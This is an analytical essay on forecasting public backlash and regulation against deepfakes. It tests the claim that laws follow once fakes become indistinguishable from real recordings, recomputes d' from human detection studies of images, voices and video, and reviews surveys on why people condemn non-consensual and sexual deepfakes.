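# Forecasting When Realistic AI Images, Voices and Video Will Provoke Public Backlash and Regulation

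## What is being forecast, and the claim under test

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that software has generated or substantially altered. Since the late 2010s they have become much more realistic, and the tools for making them have become cheap. Over the same period, companies and governments have restricted some uses but not others. By July 2026, 49 of the 50 US states had passed at least one law on deepfakes, the best-known kind of synthetic media (Ryan, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, Ballotpedia, 2026). A European Union ban on nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A forecast in this field predicts which use will be restricted next, and by when. One natural hypothesis is that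 people tolerate fakes until the fakes become too realistic.

Two American cases count against that answer. In late February 2021 a TikTok account named @deeptomcruise posted clips of what looked like the actor Tom Cruise. Chris Umé, a Belgian visual effects specialist, made them (Kahn, 2021, *Here's who created those viral Tom Cruise deepfake videos*). *Slick Tom Cruise Deepfakes Signal That Near Flawless Forgeries May Be Here* (Michigan Public, 2021) described new fears about believable fakes, and Umé told Kahn that he favoured legislation (Kahn, 2021, *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos*). But the clips also drew tens of millions of views, and ABC17 News reported that their popularity led to a company, Metaphysic, which Umé helped launch that June to make advertisements and restore old film.

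The cruder fake, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread widely on social media two years earlier, in May 2019. CBS News reported that someone had slowed genuine footage so that she seemed to slur her words. Marc Berman, a member of the California Assembly, responded with a bill, AB 730, which Courthouse News Service's *California Senate Approves Anti-Deepfake Bill Despite Free Speech Concerns* (2019) described as inspired by the video. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 3 October. The law forbids distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate in the 60 days before an election, with actual malice and with intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, unless the material carries a notice that it has been manipulated. *New Election Integrity Measure Signed into Law* (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, 2019), which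 announced the signing, called the Pelosi video "very low quality and clearly fake".

The two cases make a poor experiment because they differ in more than realism. The Cruise clips were comic and came from an account whose name disclosed that they were fake, whereas the Pelosi video showed a leading politician a year before an election. Berman's office also argued that hyper-realistic fakes could be even more disruptive, so legislators were acting partly on the realism they expected. The comparison shows only that more realistic fakes do not always have greater legal consequences.

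### Terms

A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. The Pelosi video was a cheap fake, which is misleading media made with simple editing, such as slowing or cropping, rather than AI. "Digital replica" is the legal term for a computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness.

Realism, or fidelity, is how closely a synthetic output resembles a genuine recording to an ordinary viewer or listener. The indistinguishability threshold is the point at which people can do no better than guess whether something is synthetic or genuine. Researchers estimate it by asking people to sort a mixture of the two.

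Many published definitions of deepfakes require realism. *Deepfakes and Democracy* describes deepfakes as mimicking genuine recordings with near-perfect accuracy. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) reports that Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include the large technology companies, defines synthetic media as highly realistic and not identifiable as synthetic by the average person. Requiring realism is reasonable for a body writing guidance, but it makes every deepfake law a law about realistic fakes by definition, so nobody can test whether realism led to the law. The definition of a deepfake given above therefore leaves out realism.

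Backlash is a rise in public condemnation large enough to bring demands to stop or restrict a practice. An expert expressing worry in an interview does not count, nor does private distaste. Regulation is a binding rule that a public authority makes or enforces. Leibowicz uses the broader term "governance", which also includes company policies, technical standards and norms, so a platform's new terms of service are governance but not regulation.

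### Outcomes that a forecast can name

A forecast needs an event that either happens or does not. Five such events, ordered from least to most legal weight, cover most of what people mean when they predict a reaction to synthetic media.

1. A company changes its rules. In January 2026 the platform X announced measures against intimate fakes after an outcry over sexualised images from its chatbot, Grok. According to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, the measures did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant.
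2. An agency acts under existing law. The European Commission began an investigation of X the same month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* recounts.
3. A legislator introduces a bill. This is cheap to do and happens constantly.
4. A legislature enacts a statute, as California did with AB 730.
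5. The statute survives in court. Ryan reports that a federal district judge struck down a California law on political deepfakes in 2025 and that the state has appealed.

Events need not happen in this order. X and the Commission acted within weeks of each other, and California had a statute about five months after the Pelosi video. But it is easy to underestimate how far a bill is from becoming law. *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026) reports that the committee unanimously backed the NO FAKES Act, a US bill against unauthorised digital replicas, in the summer of 2026. A bill that clears committee must still pass on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that one senator, Ted Cruz, blocked a bill there on 30 September that would let people sue over deepfakes.

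Someone who said in January 2021 that "there will be a backlash against deepfakes" could not be proved right or wrong. A month later the Cruise clips raised new fears but also amused tens of millions of viewers, and the forecast doesn't define what counts as a backlash. It also has no deadline, so it can never turn out false. A testable forecast names an actor, an act and a date, as in "By 31 December 2027 the US Congress will have enacted a statute that lets people sue over unauthorised digital replicas of their voice or likeness." Anyone can check that against the public record. A forecaster can also give it a probability, say 30 percent, and over many such questions can see whether events with a 30 percent forecast happen about three times in ten.

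A forecasting question about deepfake laws needs to name the source that will settle it, as well as a date, because published counts differ. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), from a government-relations firm, counted 301 state deepfake bills in 2025, of which 68 (23 percent) were signed into law. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, from a University of Denver group that tracks state AI bills, counted 125 bills introduced in 2025 and puts the enactment rate for regulatory bills since 2019 at roughly 8 percent. The two rates cover different periods and the sources sort bills differently, but a forecaster who takes a base rate (how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases) from MultiState will start almost three times higher than one who uses CAID's.

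Smaller differences also matter when a question depends on a number. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election-deepfake laws in June 2026, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Ryan counted 33 a month later but noted that the laws in Massachusetts and Hawaii are no longer in effect, which may explain the whole difference. A question therefore has to specify whether it counts laws enacted or laws in force.

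### The threshold claim

The threshold claim is that once AI outputs pass a given level of realism, the public stops tolerating them and starts condemning them, and laws follow. The indistinguishability threshold is the obvious level to choose because researchers can measure it. The claim has two forms, and different evidence refutes each.

In the strong form of the claim, once a given kind of AI output becomes indistinguishable from recordings, condemnation and then a statute follow within a stated period, whatever people use the output for. A use that stays accepted long after its outputs became convincing would refute this.

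The weak form of the claim is that realism is necessary but not sufficient for backlash and regulation. No use of AI draws both public condemnation and a statute before its outputs cross the realism threshold, but outputs may cross it without provoking either. A law provoked by a crude fake would refute this.

At face value, the Cruise clips count against the strong form and the Pelosi video against the weak one. A defender of the strong form can always say that the law is still coming, so the period has to be fixed beforehand. A defender of the weak form can say that California was legislating against the fakes it expected. *California lawmaker targets fake candidate videos after doctored Pelosi footage* (2019) partly supports this defense. It reports Berman saying that he wanted to get ahead of the problem, but also that the bill would cover crude edits like the Pelosi clip. And if expected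 realism counts as realism, the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because at any date since 2017 somebody has expected better fakes. To be worth testing, it has to refer to what the tools could do when the legislature acted.

The weak form is still the more plausible of the two, and some scholarship tends to support it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) treats realistic content as only the entry point to harm and attributes much of the damage to low cost, high volume and a close fit between the fake and its target. Leibowicz offers the weak form less support, observing that manipulation without AI may do just as much harm. The EU ban covers "realistic" material showing an identifiable person without consent, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), but this wording defines the ban's scope without explaining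 why lawmakers wanted it, so it isn't clear evidence for the weak form.

The threshold claim makes a fairly sharp prediction about timing. If still images, voices and video cross the threshold at different dates, laws on each should arrive in the same order. The general surge in lawmaking is a much weaker test of the claim. In the states whose sessions follow the calendar year, CAID found one deepfake bill in 2022, 59 in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 125 in 2025, and it links the jump to the spread of image generators and voice-cloning services that anyone could use. Those tools made fakes more realistic and easier to produce at the same time, so wider access could explain the surge just as well as greater realism.

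### Three rival explanations

One rival view is that deepfakes are the latest in a series of panics, since new media regularly provoke alarm out of proportion to the harm they do. *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) raises this possibility in its title and looks to institutions rather than digital fixes for a remedy. *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) compares present worries with centuries of fakery. Mike Masnick was blunter, writing on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act targets a threat that never really materialised, though he was complaining about watermarking rules, not nudification.

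If panic drives the laws, alarm should peak while a medium is new, before the fakes are convincing or harm is documented, and then subside even as the fakes improve. The record so far fits this poorly, since Ryan finds that 87 percent of state deepfake laws date from 2024 or later, long after the first scare. Anyone defending the panic explanation has to treat the generators of the early 2020s as a new medium that caused its own panic. States had enacted 58 deepfake bills by late July 2026, down from 64 by the same point in 2025, which could mean that alarm is fading or that states have fewer gaps left to fill in their laws.

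A second rival explanation is that the public objects to fakes that injure identifiable people without their consent. A fake then need only be good enough to humiliate or defraud. This fits well with CAID's account of which bills succeed: those on sexual deepfakes name a victim, define a harmful act and attach a penalty. If the explanation is right, laws should follow reports of victims, however realistic the fakes are, and convincing fakes that hurt nobody should stay legal. New York's rule that advertisements must label AI-generated people who stand in for actors, described in Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026), is harder to explain this way. A synthetic performer need not copy anyone, so there may be no identifiable victim.

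The remaining rival explanation is that, of the many practices that upset people, the ones that lead to statutes are those where an organised interest wants a rule and has a bill or an existing code it can use. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, sponsored another of California's 2019 deepfake bills, according to CEB's *On the Frontier of the 2020 Election Season California Legislates Deepfakes* (2019), and the Recording Academy backs the NO FAKES Act. AB 730 itself began in February 2019 as a measure on voter preregistration, and LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) shows the June amendments that turned it into a bill on deceptive media. The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, was already in progress when the Grok affair broke, and Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw it as an opportunity to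 close a gap. If this explanation is right, laws should cluster around legislative sessions, elections and bills already in progress, and their timing should depend little on what the software can do.

These explanations can all be true of the same law. The EU ban had victims, realistic images and a legislative vehicle. Cases where only some of them apply are more useful, such as harm without realism, or realism and harm without an organised backer.

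### Chronology, 2017 to December 2026

- 2017: Nudification apps first become popular, by the account of Euronews (2026).
- 17 April 2018: BuzzFeed publishes a fake address by Barack Obama, which Rini (2019), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, cites.
- May 2019: The slowed Pelosi video spreads.
- 2019: California, Texas and Virginia enact the first state deepfake laws, according to Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*.
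- 2020: Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times lead an initiative to attach signed records of origin to media files.
- Late February 2021: The first Tom Cruise clips appear on TikTok.
- July 2023: The White House publishes voluntary commitments by AI companies on signalling AI-generated content.
- Early 2024: Hong Kong police describe a fraud that used a fabricated video meeting.
- 2025: A federal judge strikes down a California law on political deepfakes.
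- January 2026: The Grok outcry begins, and the European Commission investigates X.
- Spring 2026: The European Parliament votes 569 to 45 for a ban on nudification tools, as heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* reports.
- 7 May 2026: EU lawmakers agree on the ban.
- June 2026: New York's labelling rule for synthetic performers takes effect.
- 18 June 2026: The NO FAKES Act clears committee, the date that Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) carries.
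- September 2026: Newsom signs a similar advertising law over the industry's objections, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).
- 30 September 2026: Cruz blocks a deepfake bill on the Senate floor.
- 2 December 2026: The EU ban on nudification tools takes effect.

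## How realism is measured and where it stands

In the usual test of realism, people see genuine and synthetic items one at a time and label each as real or AI-generated. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. When half the items are synthetic, guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy, so a score near 50 percent seems to show that people can't tell the difference.

Accuracy is often a misleading measure of how well people detect AI content, because viewers lean towards one answer. When half the items are fake, someone who calls everything AI scores 50 percent without looking. When most are fake, the same habit can look like skill. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, showed 225 people 22 video clips, 12 of them AI-manipulated. The viewers were right 54.7 percent of the time, and calling every clip AI would have scored 54.5 percent. But they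 called 44.5 percent of the fakes AI and 33.1 percent of the genuine clips, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

The share of fakes that viewers catch can also mislead on its own, because viewers call some genuine clips fake too. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed silent five-second clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 student volunteers, who called 24 percent of the genuine clips fake. Viewers should therefore call a flawless synthetic clip fake about 24 percent of the time, not 50. They caught 52.6 percent of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues describe as near chance, but that is more than double the rate for genuine clips.

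### The sensitivity index

Psychologists separate ability from leaning with a measure called d' (pronounced "d-prime"). It uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that viewers call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that they call AI. Then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. When d' is zero, viewers label fakes as AI exactly as often as they label genuine items as AI, and the fakes have reached the indistinguishability threshold. For a viewer who favors neither answer, a d' of 1 means about 69 percent accuracy and a d' of 2 means about 84 percent.

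A video experiment by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, makes a good worked example. Their 87 participants watched 36 silent clips, half of them genuine, and could replay each one as often as they liked. The 18 synthetic clips came from three methods, with six clips each: text-to-video, which works from a written description; outpainting, which extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame; and image-to-video, which animates a still picture. Participants correctly called 64 percent of the genuine clips real, so the false-alarm rate was 36 percent, and z(0.36) is −0.358. The hit rates then give:

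- Text-to-video (43 percent called AI): −0.176 + 0.358 = 0.18
- Outpainting (49 percent): −0.025 + 0.358 = 0.33
- Image-to-video (79 percent): 0.806 + 0.358 = 1.16

Participants were slightly able to tell text-to-video clips from genuine ones. They suspected 43 percent of the text-to-video clips, which seems worse than guessing, but they suspected genuine clips even less often. They could spot image-to-video clips fairly well.

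These values are approximate because they come from pooled rates. It would be better to calculate d' for each person and average the results, because people differ in how suspicious they are. There were also only six clips per method, so a different six could have changed the values considerably. Each method used a different model, so we can't tell whether the method or the model made the difference.

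The same correction changes one of the study's findings about subject matter. Sarfraz and colleagues report that outpainting was easiest to detect in natural scenery, where participants caught 61 percent of it. But participants also called about 52 percent of the genuine scenery AI, so the detection rate mostly reflects their suspicion of landscapes. The d' for scenery is only about 0.2, below the figure for outpainting as a whole.

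A tendency to answer "AI" or "real" can also hide a large difference in ability. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave people and AI models the same portraits to judge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 88.6 percent accurate and adults in their twenties were 88.5 percent accurate. But the model's d', which measures the ability to tell real from fake separately from that tendency, was 3.41, against 2.33 for the young adults. The model caught every fake but also called 22.7 percent of the real photographs AI, which brought its accuracy down to about the young adults' level.

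### Still images

Two experiments on pictures of people, both using generators from 2025, produced very different results. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, December 2025) reported 54 percent accuracy among 165 users who judged 20 images per session, which works out to a d' of about 0.19. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 adults on 20 portraits each, half of them photographs and the rest from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Mean accuracy was 85.2 percent, for a d' of roughly 2.1.

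Selection probably explains part of the gap. Pavão ran each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney and kept the most convincing results, reasoning that people who post fakes online do the same. Kim and Kim had each generator recreate a real photograph, and they first gave participants four practice items with feedback. Pavão's figure therefore better reflects what a careful faker can achieve. Accuracy still varied widely across Pavão's selected images and the photographs mixed in with them, from 26 percent on the most deceptive picture to 87 percent on the least.

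Synthetic faces had supposedly passed the threshold years earlier. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid showing that people could find AI faces both realistic and more trustworthy than real ones. That result was evidence against the uncanny valley, the older idea that an almost human likeness repels people. Yet in Kim and Kim's experiment, people caught most of the portraits from newer generators. Kim and Kim don't conclude that people have improved, because the generators and the test had changed as well. Still, portraits from a newer generator can evidently be easier to spot than those from an older one, so passing the threshold in one experiment doesn't show that a whole medium has passed it.

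### Voices

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark any stretch that sounded artificial in 20 recordings, rather than judge each recording as a whole. The listeners marked 8.3 percent of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6 percent of the authentic speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen call the 8.3 percent below chance, but chance isn't 50 percent in this task, because leaving speech unmarked counts as answering "real". They also calculated a d' of 0.43 for the listeners as a group, which is low but above zero.

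Even that score may understate what the listeners heard. Their combined marks covered some part of all five fully synthetic recordings and no part of four of the five authentic ones, so they might have scored much better on a yes-or-no question. Listeners also rated the synthetic recordings lower for quality, so they apparently heard a difference that they didn't report as fakery.

A synthetic narrator only has to sound human, but a cloned voice, such as a relative's in a scam call, also has to sound like the person it copies. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played pairs of recordings of public figures to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners said yes to 69 percent of pairs made up of two different real recordings of one person, and to 59 percent of pairs made up of a real recording and a clone of that person. By this measure the clones were close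 to the real voices but did not yet match them. In an earlier experiment by Barrington and colleagues, described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person around 80 percent of the time, but were right only about 60 percent of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated.

### Groups

Outside experiments, people can ask each other whether something is real. Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI do this with images and videos. Elmas studied 285 posts there in which the submitter already knew the answer and gave it to a bot to reveal later. The group's combined view was right 72.3 percent of the time. It identified 95 of the 119 AI items but also called 55 of the 166 real ones AI, for a d' of about 1.3. These results are an imperfect measure of realism because submitters choose what to post and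 are the only source for the correct answers.

Groups also have an advantage because someone may find the original, for example through a reverse image search, which can expose a fake clip even if it fools everyone who watches it. Only 3.9 percent of the comments that gave reasons cited a source check, compared with 20.6 percent of the bot's summaries of whole discussions.

### Many thresholds

How often people detect a fake image depends heavily on which generator made it. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 laypeople to judge whether photographs like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, were real or fake. They gave six generators the same prompts to make the fakes. Participants caught 93 percent of the images from the weakest generator and 48.5 percent of those from the strongest. Tan and colleagues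 call the lower figure indistinguishable from chance, but participants called fewer of the real photographs fake (35.8 percent), which gives a d' of about 0.33, where 0 would mean they could not tell fake from real.

The table lists these results alongside the others, with d' calculated from the pooled rates. It omits the speech experiment because the task was too different.

| Experiment | Synthetic material | Fakes called AI | Genuine items called AI | d' |
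|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Hand-picked Midjourney images of people | 52% | 44% | 0.19 |
| Kim and colleagues, reanalysing Kim and Kim's data | Portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photos, strongest generator | 48.5% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photos, weakest generator | 93% | 36% | 1.8 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Text-to-video | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
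| Sarfraz and colleagues | Image-to-video | 79% | 36% | 1.16 |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking, LTX 2.3 image-to-video | 25% | 24% | 0.04 |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking, Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Recompressed video | 44.5% | 33% | 0.30 |

The clips from Lightricks' LTX 2.3 model are the only entry practically at the threshold. They were image-to-video clips. Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study found that kind of clip easiest to detect, and the ones they saw came from an earlier Lightricks model. So neither the image-to-video method nor the maker's name predicts how detectable a clip will be. A generator's reputation doesn't either. Of the seven generators that Shykula and colleagues used, Grok Imagine ranked highest on a public quality leaderboard, but viewers detected its clips most often.

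What a picture shows can also affect the false-alarm rate. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people called 51.3 percent of genuine receipts fake, compared with 27.5 percent of genuine photographs of defective products.

Detection also varies by viewer. In the portrait data, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 88.5 percent among people in their twenties to 65.9 percent among those in their sixties, so the same portraits were much nearer the threshold for older people. Training can improve detection. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports a rise in d' of 0.36 after a training session. General expertise may not be enough, since the 13 AI specialists in Liu and colleagues' survey did no better than the undergraduates.

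The effects of viewing conditions are harder to establish. In Kim and Kim's experiment, participants on computers did 3.65 percentage points better than those on phones, but they chose their own device, so the device may not have caused the difference. Liu and colleagues put every clip in their survey through the kind of compression that social media platforms apply, which erases fine detail. Their viewers did poorly, but without uncompressed clips for comparison, it's unclear how much of the difficulty the compression caused. Looking longer seems to help only up to a point. Pavão found that answers became more reliable with more viewing time, and that correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones only after about 15 seconds. Tan and colleagues' participants generally took longer, and their accuracy fell from 72 percent for the fastest fifth of answers to about 61 percent for the slowest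 fifth, probably because people spent longer on images they couldn't decide about.

### Forecasts tied to "the" threshold

If someone predicts that a law will follow within two years of AI video becoming indistinguishable from real recordings, there is no agreed date from which to count the two years. In a single experiment with the same viewers, one generator's clips were at the threshold of being indistinguishable and another's were far from it. Someone who wants the prediction to succeed could therefore wait for the law to pass and then choose an experiment that fits.

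This problem also affects the threshold claim's prediction about the order of laws, because the experiments don't show the order in which still images, voices and video crossed the threshold. Values of d' run from 0.19 to about 2.1 for still images and from 0.04 to 1.4 for video, so the spread within each medium obscures any difference between the two. For a fair test, researchers have to choose a narrower measure, such as one based on hand-picked portraits seen by untrained adults, before anyone looks at the dates of the laws.

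A forecasting question about realism also needs a cut-off for d', because no finite experiment can show that d' is exactly zero. A usable question might be: "By 31 December 2027, will two independent studies, each with at least 200 untrained adults, report a d' below 0.2 for clips of a person speaking, averaged over at least five generators?" The answer would show whether one kind of realism had arrived by that date, but not whether people condemn fakes more once they can't detect them. The EU's ban on nudification tools also uses the word "realistic", but as a legal test rather than a value of d'.

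A forecaster who tracks only the share of fakes that people catch can get the trend wrong. Over the year that Elmas studied, the Reddit group became more likely to call any item AI. Its odds of misjudging a real item rose significantly, its success on AI items improved at a similar rate, and its overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The share of fakes caught would suggest that fakes had become less convincing, but the main change was that people had become more suspicious.

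## What people condemn in a synthetic image or voice

The threshold claim assumes that people condemn a fake more as it becomes more realistic. Whether they do should depend on what they object to, and they have at least four grounds:

- Deception: the fake leads its audience to believe something false.
- Use without consent: someone has copied a person's face, body or voice without permission.
- Injury: the fake sexualises a person or damages their reputation.
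- Loss of work or credit: a synthetic performance or picture takes a job, a fee or recognition from a human.

Someone who passes off a fake nude of a colleague as a photograph gives people all of the first three grounds for condemnation. But these grounds don't always occur together. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed people a synthetic witness who accuses a politician of a hit-and-run. Such a video can injure the politician without using his face or voice. Similarly, an actor can lose an advertising job to an invented figure that copies no one. Lawyers often approach commercial fakes through the use of someone's likeness, and Preminger and Kugler (2024) discuss deepfakes as a special type of such use. That approach does little for an actor replaced by an invented figure.

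### The labelling test

A label can help separate deception from the other grounds for condemnation. If people object to a fake because it deceives, a clear notice that it is fake should remove most of the blame. The notice should make no difference to an objection about consent, because the person depicted still hasn't given permission. It should reduce blame for injury if the damage depends on viewers believing the fake, but not if the image humiliates the person even when viewers know it is fake.

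Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of US adults to judge deepfake videos. Participants considered pornographic deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful, and they overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong, though it substantially reduced how wrong other deepfakes seemed. Among those other deepfakes, participants objected much more to videos that showed something inherently defamatory, such as illegal drug use.

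Deception therefore seems to account for much of the blame for non-sexual fakes but little of the blame for sexual ones. Kugler and Pace argue from this difference that US courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, and that defamation law is probably the only way to deal with other deepfakes.

Labeling art as AI-made can make matters worse for whoever used the AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that the works people like tend to be ones they believe a human made, whether or not one did, and cites evidence that ratings fall when people learn afterwards that AI made a work. A lower rating is not condemnation, but it suggests that people care who deserves credit for a work, and a label that prevents deception also reveals that no human painter deserves it.

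### Labels that only partly work

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that labelled fakes often still influence people, contrary to what the labelling test assumes. In their second experiment, 275 Americans learned about a fictional local official, John Carter. Some then watched a deepfake in which he admits to taking a bribe, with or without a warning that it was fake. A control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

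The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a specific warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed about 63 percent of the video's effect, though each group had only 34 to 48 people.

Disbelief in the warning could explain only some of the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received a warning agreed that the video was fake, and 54 percent of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Only 12 percent of the control group found him guilty based on what they had watched. A third experiment had a similar result with a different kind of deepfake, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The share of viewers who believed her guilty because of the video fell from 87.5 percent without a warning to 56 percent with one.

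Spearing and colleagues tested their hit-and-run accusation on a larger sample of 1,250 people in the UK. Their warning also reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not eliminate it.

The people in these experiments are fictional, so participants may have called them guilty in the way filmgoers call a character guilty, knowing that the events are scripted. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Both teams also measured only the harm to the person accused, by asking about that person's guilt. They didn't ask whether participants condemned the person who made the fake.

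Even so, the results make one outcome of the labelling test harder to interpret. When a label doesn't reduce blame, people may still be objecting to deception. They may expect the label to fail, and blame the maker for the damage that a labelled fake will still do. This could explain Kugler and Pace's result for pornographic deepfakes.

Their result for other deepfakes has a different problem. A label shows that the video is fake, but it also suggests that its maker meant no harm. Either could reduce blame. An experiment could separate the two by varying who adds the label. If blame dropped only when the maker added it, people would be judging intent. If it dropped just as much when a platform labelled a fake that its maker had tried to pass off as real, people would mainly care whether viewers are misled.

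Interviews with women in Bangladesh show that a label might do little outside the laboratory. Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, spoke to 15 women aged 18 to 45, who expected a woman shown in a sexual deepfake to be blamed and shamed even by people who knew it was fake. After peers circulated sexual images with her face in them, a 23-year-old student, whom they call Riya, was pressured to resign from every student organisation she belonged to. Her mother told her to give up her studies. Riya didn't go to the police, partly because she feared that a complaint would attract media attention.

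Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common such reactions are, but the reactions matter for a forecast of regulation because they suggest that a deepfake can outrage a community without causing any backlash against the practice. In these accounts, the community condemns the victim, and several women thought it safer to stay silent than to report a fake.

### How much consent matters by itself

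In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The descriptions varied in what the video showed (the respondent in a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something), who made it (an intimate partner or a stranger) and why (to harm the respondent, for entertainment or for sexual pleasure). Each respondent judged three of the 18 possible combinations.

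When respondents explained why making a video was unacceptable, they most often mentioned the lack of consent. Yet none of the 18 videos had the subject's consent, and reactions varied widely. When a partner made the video for entertainment, only 32 percent objected if it showed them playing a sport, and 45 percent if it showed them saying something. Even the least objectionable video of sexual acts, made by a partner for sexual pleasure, was unacceptable to 82 percent. Each figure is based on roughly 50 people, but the gap between sport and sex is too large to be due to chance.

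People cite consent, but its absence alone doesn't provoke strong condemnation. The video's content and the maker's motive also matter. When the maker wanted to cause harm, the odds of a more favourable rating were about 49 times higher for a sporting video than for a sexual one, but they were only about four times higher when the maker wanted sexual pleasure. Both figures have wide margins of error. Some respondents found it creepy that anyone would make a video of them playing sport for sexual pleasure, although the video itself would show nothing embarrassing.

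In the typical scenario, about 90 percent of respondents objected to making the video and about 94 percent to sharing it. Far fewer, a median of 53 percent, objected to seeking out such videos.

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, found the same order in a much larger survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries. Respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). They rated sharing deepfake pornography of an ordinary person 0.68 points higher than viewing it. Whether the victim was a celebrity changed ratings by only 0.03 points. Only 28 percent of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography before the survey, so people evidently can condemn this use of the technology without long exposure to it or a well-known scandal.

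Respondents to the survey also thought that sharing a real intimate image without consent deserved criminal punishment more than sharing a deepfake did, by 0.27 points, and that secretly filming someone was worse than making a deepfake, by 0.56 points. Kugler and Pace's participants, however, judged making and sharing a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a real image, and slightly more blameworthy. But Kugler and Pace asked about making and sharing together, while Umbach and colleagues asked about each separately. In both studies, people strongly condemned deepfakes even though they knew the images were fake.

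### Whether a fake can wrong someone without harming them

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that merely making a deepfake can wrong someone, even if it never harms them. Philosophers call this a bare wronging. The usual example is a trespasser who enters a house, damages nothing and leaves. The owner is no worse off but still has grounds for complaint. On this view, most explanations of why deepfakes are wrong are incomplete because they focus on harms such as distress, a lost job or a misled public.

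Kirkpatrick's main case comes from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A woman posts ordinary pictures of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. The technology guarantees that nobody but him will ever know the video exists. If he has still done something wrong, harm can't be the reason. Kirkpatrick argues that it is wrong because people have an interest in deciding what others may do with their likeness, and he has taken this decision away from her.

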